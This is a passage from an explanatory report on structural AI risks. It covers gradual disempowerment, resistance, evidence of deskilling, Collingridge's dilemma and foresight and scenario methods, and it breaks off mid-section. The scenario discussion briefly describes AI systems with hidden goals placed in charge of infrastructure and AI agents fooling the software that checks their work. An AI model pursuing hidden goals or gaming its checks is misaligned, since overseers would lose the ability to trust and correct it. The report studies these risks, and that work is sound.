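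Human oversight of companies might shrink even if their AI managers faithfully serve the shareholders. A board may tell its AI manager to consult it less often because the consultations slow the company down. Each board would prefer that all boards kept being consulted, but none wants to be the only one. It is less clear why oversight would shrink so far that companies let their shareholders starve without noticing they were running out of food.

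Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to disaster. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity. An electricity grid can weaken in a similar way to the accumulative hypothesis, losing its spare power stations one by one without causing a blackout, then failing in a cold week it would once have survived.

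Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the story, fake videos make public debate nearly impossible, criminals take over household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She assumes these events rather than forecasting them. Her point is that the harms make each other worse, since a public that trusts no source of news is harder to organise against a cyberattack or a recession.

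Kasirzadeh would therefore look for different warning signs than Kulveit's group would. Her account implies that society becomes visibly more fragile and recovers more slowly or less completely. In the group's account, human influence could decline even while growth was rapid and public services were excellent.

### Do these accounts leave out resistance?

In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička objected, in *Why do we need social singularity*, that the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group all make the danger worse. He finds no balancing loops in which people notice what is happening, interpret it and resist, so in their accounts society seems to slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

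Jedlička can draw on many historical examples of opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to win protection against AI. He thinks future resistance could be stronger because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who are good at organising. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, which could lead to a political conflict with no predictable winner.

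What people believe about AI also matters, because they act on it. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for redundancies, it may demand restrictions even where bad management was the cause. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely powerful AI alone disrupts society enough to redirect or stop AI's development. The open letter and the company pauses of 2026 somewhat resembled this on a small scale, since fear of future systems influenced decisions about present ones.

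Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform or global, because institutions differ between countries. He expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control of its economy to produce different outcomes from those in the United States.

His charge is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes dips, which a note explains are local recoveries. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account the government responds with more surveillance, so their resistance becomes part of a reinforcing loop. In Critch's scenario, people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

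Kulveit and colleagues accept that strikes, unrest and the threat of revolution have restrained governments, but argue that AI could weaken this restraint. This is because automated security forces would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it became large. They also recommend measures that would act as balancing loops, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work.

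Jedlička can fairly reply that a government with that much power over protest is an assumption, and that unrest might come long before anyone had built such a system. But his historical cases don't settle the matter. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it targeted.

### How much resistance would be enough?

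An invented model makes the disagreement more exact. Let D be the share of important decisions for which a society relies on AI, so that 0 means none and 1 means all. Each year D changes by

0.3D(1 − D) − kD

The first term describes how reliance on AI spreads from decisions where people already use it to decisions where they don't. The spread is slow when few decisions rely on AI, fastest in the middle, and slow again when few decisions are left to delegate. The second term describes resistance, where people take back a fraction k of the delegated decisions each year.

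If k is 0, only the reinforcing loop operates and D tends to 1. If k is 0.15, D stops rising at 0.5, where 0.3(1 − D) equals 0.15. If k is 0.3 or more, reliance dies out.

However, k need not be constant. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance fades as reliance grows, because people lose the skills and bargaining power to take decisions back. Setting k to 0.15(1 − D) is one way to represent this, and it makes the whole expression 0.15D(1 − D). D again tends to 1, but half as quickly. If Jedlička is right, resistance might instead grow as AI affects more people. If k is 0.3D, for example, reliance levels off at 0.5. The table starts each case at D = 0.1.

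| Resistance | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 16% | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Constant (k = 0.15) | 13% | 26% | 42% | 50% |
| Fades as reliance grows | 13% | 32% | 68% | 100% |
| Grows with reliance | 15% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

Gradual disempowerment could still happen despite resistance if people can no longer resist once they rely heavily on AI. After two years, the share of decisions people keep is the same to the nearest percentage point whether resistance stays constant or fades, but they eventually keep half of the decisions if it stays constant and lose them all if it fades.

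The numbers are arbitrary, and real reliance on AI varies from one area to another, so people might keep control of elections while losing it over supply chains. People also need to notice a problem before they can resist it. The company pauses of 2026 followed break-ins that everyone could see, but if a ministry's staff slowly forget how to check its forecasts, nobody is given a reason to stop.

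### Early evidence

Businesses are using more AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms about their use of it, and figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and by the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, show the share of users rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. These figures measure adoption rather than dependence. A bakery that asks a chatbot to write its advertisements counts as a user, just like a company that lets AI choose its suppliers, even though the bakery could stop tomorrow. As in the table, we can't tell from a few months of early growth whether the curve will level off.

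Employment data are more direct evidence of whether the economy needs people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. An update from August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent.

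Interest rates may instead have caused much of the gap. US rates rose sharply from March 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Advertised software jobs began to fall that year, before ChatGPT appeared in November. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this explanation by comparing occupations within the same firm at the same time and by leaving out technology companies, and the gap remained. Struggling firms alone are therefore unlikely to explain it. But the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that firms short of money cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI.

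Evidence from Denmark is also a reason for caution. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since an employer can keep its current staff on the same pay and hours while hiring fewer beginners.

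Even if AI caused the whole American gap, a shortage of entry-level jobs is far from a loss of human influence, and total employment has not collapsed. The shortage could matter later through the training loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people who never work as junior analysts can't become senior ones. Stable or rising wages would not disprove their theory at this stage, because they include a simple model in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete.

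Studies of judgement come closer to Pilditch's second and third links. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 consultants. GPT-4 helped with most of the tasks, but the researchers had designed one where it would tend to mislead. On that task, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Today's models would probably get that problem right, but consultants may still be just as willing to accept a plausible wrong answer.

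Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). People with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and it can't establish whether their confidence or their thinking habits came first.

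*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such effects can build up over a long series of conversations. An AI adviser gains influence as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, so a safety check on single answers before release would miss the danger. The argument is theoretical, but there are some data on real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that AI was distorting people's picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which uses the same classification, lists three factors that can amplify these distortions: treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to it and relying on it.

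Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such conversations daily. The figure describes the potential for harm in a conversation, not what the user did afterward.

Almost all of this research observes people while they have AI available, but testing whether delegation is reversible requires taking the AI away. Budzyń and colleagues came close to doing this in a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. Four clinics had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer, and the researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors' detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent within months. The study was not a randomised experiment, so a change in workload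 or in the patients may explain part of the fall. If the rest is a loss of skill, it affected specialists who had performed the task for years, and the clinics would not have noticed it while the AI was switched on.

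## Why does evaluating these risks call for foresight?

Researchers could detect the Polish doctors' loss of skill only because they had figures from before the clinics introduced AI. If nobody had recorded how well the doctors did on their own, there would have been nothing to compare the later results with. People who study structural risk often make a broader version of this point, which is that evaluation has to begin before anyone can see the harm. Their argument has four premises:

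1. Testing a model by itself cannot reveal harm that comes from interactions.
2. There are too few past cases to work out how often such harm occurs.
3. By the time the harm is plain, the arrangement that causes it may be locked in.
4. Remedies that need many actors to agree take years to build.

If all four are true of a risk, anyone who waits for the harm to appear will act too late. But for some risks, it is doubtful that all four are true.

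### Testing one model at a time

Developers mostly evaluate AI by giving one model a set of tasks and scoring its answers. The review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) quotes the criticism that such benchmarks treat abilities as properties of individual models.

Testing a few copies of a program can miss a problem that appears only when more copies run together. Suppose a trading program sells whenever the price has fallen by at least 1 per cent in the past minute, and each sale by one copy lowers the price by 0.2 per cent. After a 1 per cent fall, a single copy sells, the price drops by another 0.2 per cent and the selling stops. Four copies lower the price by 0.8 per cent, which is too little to make them sell again. Five identical copies lower it by 1 per cent, so they all sell again a minute later, and again after that. A tester who examined one copy, or even four together,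 would find nothing wrong.

Researchers can test many programs together, as Calvano and colleagues did with pricing software, so the premise is true only of tests on a model in isolation. But a joint test needs a realistic setting. In this example, the tester has to guess how many firms will buy the program, how much each will trade and whether the exchange will step in. That market doesn't exist yet, so even a good experiment depends on some foresight.

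Joint tests help less when most of the interaction is between governments. A navy can measure how often its software finds a submarine, but it can't run a trial to learn how a frightened rival would react.

### Too few cases to count

Car insurers can estimate next year's accidents by counting last year's, but nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war this way. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since then. If the chance of war had been 3.8 per cent every year, which adds up to about 32 per cent over a decade, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of 77 years without one. The record is therefore consistent with both a tiny risk and one that most people would find intolerable. It also comes from a period when submarines could hide, so it would be a poor guide if AI made them easy to find.

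There is more evidence about markets. Prices moved violently within minutes in the flash crash of 2010, and did so again for US government bonds in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016. There are also many recorded cyberattacks and software failures. These cases involve older technology, but an analyst can at least start from them and ask what AI would change.

Gradual disempowerment has no completed case at all. Analysts have to rely on disputed analogies, such as the one with oil-rich states.

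### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, is the standard source for the claim that harm becomes visible too late. His summary, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people can see the need, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

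Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but could not have predicted the air pollution and other social effects. Later generations could see those effects but found them hard to change.

Change becomes harder partly because technologies come to depend on each other. A city built around cars has distant suburbs, out-of-town shops and few trams, so replacing the car means changing all of these. Some people also come to benefit from keeping things as they are. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with such an interest grow up around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers would face both problems in reversing that decision,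 because it would need to hire and train people, and its managers would have to give up the savings.

But even when foresight removes one side of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of predicting harm early, people may not act on it. Oil companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923, and by 1925 public health experts were warning the US government that it could poison people. The experts were right, and change was still fairly easy, but the industry went ahead anyway. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

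Collingridge himself thought better prediction was impossible for a new technology. He instead recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. This is a serious objection to the argument for foresight, because an organisation that can monitor a new system and switch it off when something goes wrong may not need to imagine the future at all.

Croy replies that correction also requires some prediction. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it needed monitoring. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend on this without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be.

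Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how little people can know. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to predict than those of a car in 1908, because by then people had decades of experience with cars. He suggests that when knowledge is scarce, people should develop several alternatives and make sure some are easy to correct.

Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. He also wanted societies to keep their options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. Even when nobody knows much about a particular technology, people may know enough about similar decisions to avoid the biggest mistakes. For example, a government can worry about every ministry using the same language model without predicting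 how that model will fail.

### When is waiting good enough?

Whether waiting works depends on three lengths of time. Let H be the number of years until the harm is plain, R the number of years it takes to build a remedy, and L the number of years until the arrangement is locked in. Waiting for the harm is good enough if

H + R ≤ L

Suppose a ministry starts using AI to write its forecasts. The mistakes become obvious after five years, and agreeing and introducing new rules takes another four. But the last analysts who could do the work themselves retire after eight years, so the rules arrive a year too late. To avoid this, the ministry only needs to notice the possibility a year before the harm becomes obvious, which doesn't require a perfect prediction.

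The time needed to respond varies a great deal. In June 2010, about five weeks after the flash crash, US regulators approved automatic pauses for trading in individual shares. Few people had to agree, and the exchanges already had the technology. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models. They would probably have taken longer if they had started from nothing that year.

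The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging example of starting early. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued on theoretical grounds that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty in 1987, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole. The gases last so long that scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only around 2066. If research had started only after the hole was found, the treaty and the recovery would have come later still. But this case was unusually favourable, because few companies made the gases and workable substitutes existed.

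Voluntary measures can be faster than treaties. The White House Accord, for example, followed Amodei's first essay within weeks. So remedies for AI races are slow mainly when they have to be binding.

### Why unaided judgement does badly

Even people with all the information they need can misunderstand a system with delays and feedback. The best-known demonstration is the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed for management students.

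Teams of four play the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, they ship beer to the player below them and order more from the player above, and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Each team tries to keep its total cost low, but its members may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

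In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed the 11 of 48 games that had reliable records. Their 44 players included students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight every week after that, yet the players produced huge swings. On average, the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Shortages turned into gluts, and the average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had.

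The players' main mistake was to forget about beer they had ordered but not yet received. By Sterman's estimate, they took account of only about a third of it. He compares this to a diner whose meal has not arrived and who orders another every time the waiter passes. One factory player ignored the undelivered beer and ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another took full account of it, and that factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

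Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch what customers had ordered, they drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures. They also thought better demand forecasts would have helped most. Sterman accepts that forecasts would help somewhat, but says even a perfect one would not stop players from ordering too much if they ignore the beer already on order.

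Later research supports him. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, told all the players how likely each level of demand was, but the swings still grew along the chain.

Sterman points to similar swings in US production between 1947 and 1987, though he acknowledges that real managers should do better than people in a 90-minute game because they have computers and can telephone their suppliers. His results are also relevant to competition between AI developers. A company that speeds up because its rival did may not realise that the rival was responding to the company's own last acceleration.

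People also misjudge how quantities accumulate. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, gave 212 graduate students at MIT a description of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. At the time, people were emitting about twice as much carbon dioxide as nature removed. The students had to sketch an emissions path that would stop the concentration from rising, and 84 per cent drew one that would not. Nearly two-thirds believed the concentration could level off while emissions exceeded removal, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain.

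The same mistake could hide a loss of human expertise. If a profession trains 60 people a year while 100 retire, it shrinks by 40 a year even after the number of trainees has stopped falling.

In a simpler test, reported in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) showed 640 people two graphs of vaccinations or video views that had reached the same total after 20 weeks. They asked which country would reach herd immunity first, or which video was likelier to go viral. The correct answer was the one whose line was rising faster at the end. About 62 per cent of people got it right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but among those who explained their choice by the rate of increase, 95 per cent were right. In a second experiment, people did better when prompted to make a forecast. So people can often reason correctly about growth if something directs their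 attention to the right feature.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) summarises two further problems. One is hyperbolic discounting, where people give much less weight to an outcome as soon as it involves any delay. For example, someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. A government that discounts this way can sincerely plan to fund a safeguard next year, then postpone it again when next year comes.

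People also often neglect rare disasters. If something has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, an official who spends ten years in a job has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. But people may give a rare event too much weight when someone describes it vividly, so a gripping story about AI could lead them to exaggerate a risk they had neglected.

These experiments show that intuition is unreliable, but they don't show that any particular foresight method, such as scenarios, expert panels or simulations, is better.

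### Can anyone foresee structural effects?

The strongest reason to doubt that we can foresee structural effects is that they depend on the choices of millions of people. Two nineteenth-century predictions about fossil fuels show how much a careful observer can get right and wrong.

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain could not keep expanding its use of coal. Consumption was about 84 million tons in 1861 and had been growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate it would have reached 467 million tons in 1911 and about 2,600 million in 1961. Jevons used these figures to show that the growth had to stop. Britain mined about 272 million tons in 1911, and its output peaked two years later.

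Jevons was wrong about how the growth in coal use would stop. He expected coal to become more expensive as miners dug deeper, but oil and gas later replaced much of it. He had considered petroleum and even thought it better than coal for many purposes, but he dismissed it because he believed the supply was smaller and less certain.

Jevons's account of incentives has lasted better. He argued that more efficient steam engines would make steam power cheaper, so people would use more of it and burn more coal overall. Many people had expected the engines to save coal. Economists still study this effect, though its size varies and it doesn't always cancel out the savings.

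The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C for the same doubling, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Arrhenius's result was remarkable for someone working by hand with poor measurements. But he assumed that people would go on burning coal at roughly the rate of the 1890s, so he thought a large increase in carbon dioxide would take thousands of years. By 1908 he had shortened this to centuries, and he looked forward to better weather in cold countries. The concentration of carbon dioxide has risen by more than 40 per cent since 1896.

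Arrhenius was largely right about the physics but did badly on the part that depended on human choices. Jevons understood which way incentives pushed, though he was largely wrong about what would replace coal. This suggests that people can foresee some mechanisms without being able to predict dates, quantities or substitutes. Still, people remember both men partly because they were right about something important, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often such predictions succeed.

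### Does speculation distract from present harms?

Bareis and colleagues object to speculation about AI for a different reason. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so resources devoted to one imagined future can't go to other futures or to present problems. They are also suspicious of technology companies, which can attract attention and investment by describing their products as dangerously powerful.

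Researchers reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic, material or political conditions in which AI develops. The papers tended to treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. The researchers searched only two academic databases and accept that critics may publish elsewhere.

The review is good evidence about what those papers contain, but it didn't measure whether they took attention or money away from anything else. Some evidence suggests they might not. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But legislators with little time to spend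 on AI may behave differently from survey participants.

Bareis and colleagues accept that speculation can help people break out of established ways of thinking, provided that it starts from real conditions such as conflicts over computer chips, financial bubbles and the ownership of AI infrastructure. Much research on structural risk already starts from such conditions, so their objection applies more to a story in which a superintelligence suddenly appears than to a study of how banks would behave if they all bought the same model. A study like that can also help regulators now, for example by prompting them to find out which banks already share a supplier.

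### Which risks need foresight most?

The premises apply to some mechanisms much better than to others.

| Mechanism | Do tests of one model miss the harm? | Are there few past cases? | Could it lock in before people act? | Is the remedy slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races between developers | Yes, the pressure comes from rivals | Partly, other races offer some guidance | Only if a lead becomes permanent | Yes, if it has to be binding |
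| Weaker nuclear deterrence | Yes | Yes | Yes, a war can't be undone | Yes |
| Cyber conflict | Partly, tests can measure attack skills | No, attacks are common | Sometimes | Fixes are fast, treaties slow |
| Interacting trading programs | Yes, unless many run together | No | Unlikely | Often fast |
| Many firms using one model | Yes | Few with AI, several with other software | Partly, since switching is expensive | Moderately |
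| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Probably, if people lose the skills | Yes |

Regulators can manage much of the risk from trading programs with joint tests, monitoring and pauses, but this approach is inadequate for nuclear deterrence because the first clear evidence of harm might be a war. Gradual disempowerment falls between the two, since people can monitor it if they decide early enough which skills and powers to measure.

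Where the argument does hold, it supports exploring several possible futures more strongly than it supports predicting one. The shortage of past cases is a reason to begin early, but it also leaves forecasters without the data they need to estimate probabilities reliably. Anyone who makes this argument therefore can't consistently trust a precise figure for the risk.

Exploring possible futures also requires less knowledge than predicting which one will happen. Jevons had considered petroleum as a possible substitute for coal, but he wrongly assumed it would stay scarce. He could have worked out what abundant oil would mean for Britain without knowing how much oil there was. Similarly, a government can ask what would happen if AI took over most forecasting, or if its rivals adopted AI much faster than expected, without deciding how likely either is.

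But exploring scenarios isn't enough to set a budget. A regulator with ten scenarios and enough money for two safeguards still has to judge which futures are more likely or would do more damage. Croy argued, against Collingridge, that people who pay for flexibility need at least a rough idea of what they will need it for. Forecasts can help with the narrower parts of the regulator's judgement, such as how many banks will be using the same model in two years, because forecasters can check those answers and learn from their mistakes.

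## How do scenario methods work, and what do they find?

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, not necessarily the most likely way. A writer can develop one scenario in great detail, as *AI 2027* did in 2025 when it described how AI might overtake people within a few years. Governments more often want several contrasting scenarios, so they can see which plans would fail in some of them. In other methods, people trace the consequences of a single technology or play the parts of rival companies and states.

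### Scenario planning on a small scale

Suppose a banking regulator wants to prepare for AI in lending. It starts by choosing three factors that are both important and uncertain: whether AI becomes good at judging borrowers, whether lenders can buy models from many suppliers or only one, and whether lenders keep staff who can judge loans without AI. Each factor has two possible values, so there are eight combinations.

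Next, the regulator discards combinations that make no sense. It might decide that lenders would never dismiss their loan officers if AI were bad at the job, which removes two combinations and leaves six. It then picks a few that differ sharply and writes each as a story. In one, AI is good at lending, there is a single supplier and the loan officers have gone. The supplier's model develops a fault, every lender turns away sound businesses in the same week, and nobody knows how to take over.

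Finally, the regulator tests its policies against the stories. Requiring every lender to use models from two suppliers works well if there are many suppliers, but lenders can't comply if there is only one. Requiring lenders to keep some loan officers costs money in every story, but it would help a great deal in this one.

The regulator is most likely to go wrong when discarding combinations. In Pilditch's trap, organisations let their experts go because a model seems good, whether or not it is. The two combinations the regulator discarded may therefore be the most dangerous of the eight.

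### Nearly ten million futures

Real exercises need more factors, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than 18 years.

General morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, reduces the number of judgments by checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten factors with five values each produce 9,765,625 combinations. But they form only 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of values, so an analyst has 1,125 pairs to judge, which takes about 19 hours at a minute each. When the analyst rejects a pair as incompatible, a computer deletes every combination that contains it. The first rejection removes 390,625 combinations. If the analyst rejected each pair with a probability of one in five, about 425 combinations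 would be left on average.

Checking pairs doesn't catch every contradiction. A flat can be large and central, central and cheap, or cheap and large, but rarely all three.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied the method to AI in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2023). According to a summary by Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, they chose 14 factors, including how fast the technology changes, which region leads, how intense the race is and what international bodies exist. The factors had 47 values in total, giving 15,116,544 possible combinations. The researchers surveyed experts about each factor and used the answers to group the values into four scenarios, named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

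This made a huge set of possibilities small enough to think about. But Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are clusters of expert forecasts, so they can predict the future only as well as the experts can. The method can also miss neglected dangers. If experts wrongly believe that two developments can't happen together, it will tend to leave out the futures in which they do.

Hua and Belfield took a different approach to studying whether EU competition law would still work as AI develops. Their factors gave 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against one factor at a time. This takes much less work but can miss structural risks, which often depend on a combination of factors. In the race model, for example, the same lead can be dangerous or harmless, depending on the enmity between the teams.

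A third option is to map how risk factors affect each other. Clarke and colleagues, in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, mapped 26 factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through each other. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one factor and trace its effects through the map. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile because it requires getting many connections right at the start, in a situation nobody has seen before.

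### Five British futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. The office, which advises ministers and officials on science, made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Comparing each outcome with every other reduced these to 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five most likely, and the office gives no probabilities.

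By 2026 the office had to rewrite all its evidence and all five scenarios, because AI had changed so much. The uncertainties lasted better. The office kept them broadly as they were, except that it separated job losses from the adoption of AI. The six are now:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies, countries and the public share access to it
- how secure and controllable it is
- how much people use it
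- how far it replaces workers
- how well countries cooperate

The office scores each from 1 to 5. The table gives its five scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | A fall in the AI market, public opposition and little economic benefit |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many countries and companies have advanced AI, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
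| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Countries share safety standards but struggle to check who follows them |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Large and sudden job losses, with most profits going overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race in which safety loses out, and AI systems with hidden goals |

Transformation Economy is the clearest case of structural risk. Its AI systems are generally safe, and the harm doesn't depend on anyone misusing them. Companies adopt them quickly because it is profitable, many office workers lose their jobs, and Britain becomes more dependent on the United States. Take-Off has a structural cause but ends in something closer to an accident. Developers and governments hurry because of their rivals, and they put AI systems that picked up unintended goals during training in charge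 of critical infrastructure.

Open Frontier and Transformation Economy also show a conflict between remedies. When many suppliers offer advanced AI, Britain depends less on any one of them, but criminals can get it more easily. A minister who wants to break up concentrated power would welcome the competition in Open Frontier, but one responsible for cyber defence might not.

The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. This is sensible for a policy exercise, but it removes an important balancing loop. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads governments to intervene. The scenarios still include some resistance. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and deter some organisations from using it, much as Jedlička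 would expect. But anyone who reads the darker scenarios as forecasts for Britain will overlook how its government responds.

Another assumption is that more capable AI will generally be adopted more widely. The office says this could be wrong, since laws, habits or limited access might hold people back. Yet none of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use. The Bank of England found something like that combination in 2026, when financial firms had access to advanced models but kept them out of core decisions. A department concerned with finance might want to write that scenario itself.

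The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has also published five scenarios. It plots them on a chart by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. In The Plateau, a shortage of training data slows progress, and AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their work instead of getting better at the work. A chart with two axes is easy to remember and to explain to a minister, but this one doesn't show trust between countries, which can appear only in the scenarios' stories.

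In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) worked with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, on AI scenarios for national security. A national security exercise is well suited to examining rivalry between states, but it is less likely to cover the effects of several lenders buying the same model.

### The futures wheel

Scenario planners choose their factors before they begin, so they can easily miss an effect that nobody thought of. The futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn introduced in the early 1970s, is a simple way to look for such effects. A group writes a new technology or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers around it, then ask the same question about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough. If every entry leads to three more, the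 group lists 39 consequences (3 + 9 + 27).

Take a griefbot, an AI system that imitates a dead relative using old messages and recordings. One branch of the wheel might run as follows:

1. Families keep talking to a dead parent and ask the griefbot what it would have wanted.
2. Relatives who disagree about a will bring the griefbot's answers to court.
3. Courts around the world face so many cases about AI imitations that justice slows down and people lose trust in it.

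The third step comes from a study by Fröhling and colleagues, whose published lists give only the end of each chain. The first two steps are invented here to show how a group might reach the third.

A chain like this can feel more convincing than it should. If each of the three steps has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 12.5 per cent chance of happening. The group's diagram is also a tree, so it leaves out the loops that many structural risks depend on. Some facilitators address this in the last round by asking how the new consequences affect the original subject. In the example, slow courts might lead more families to let the griefbot settle their disputes, which would turn the chain into a reinforcing loop.

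### Futures wheels run by AI agents

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether language models could do this kind of brainstorming. They chose four uses of AI, from an established product to an idea nobody had built: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a griefbot, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with services that assist them.

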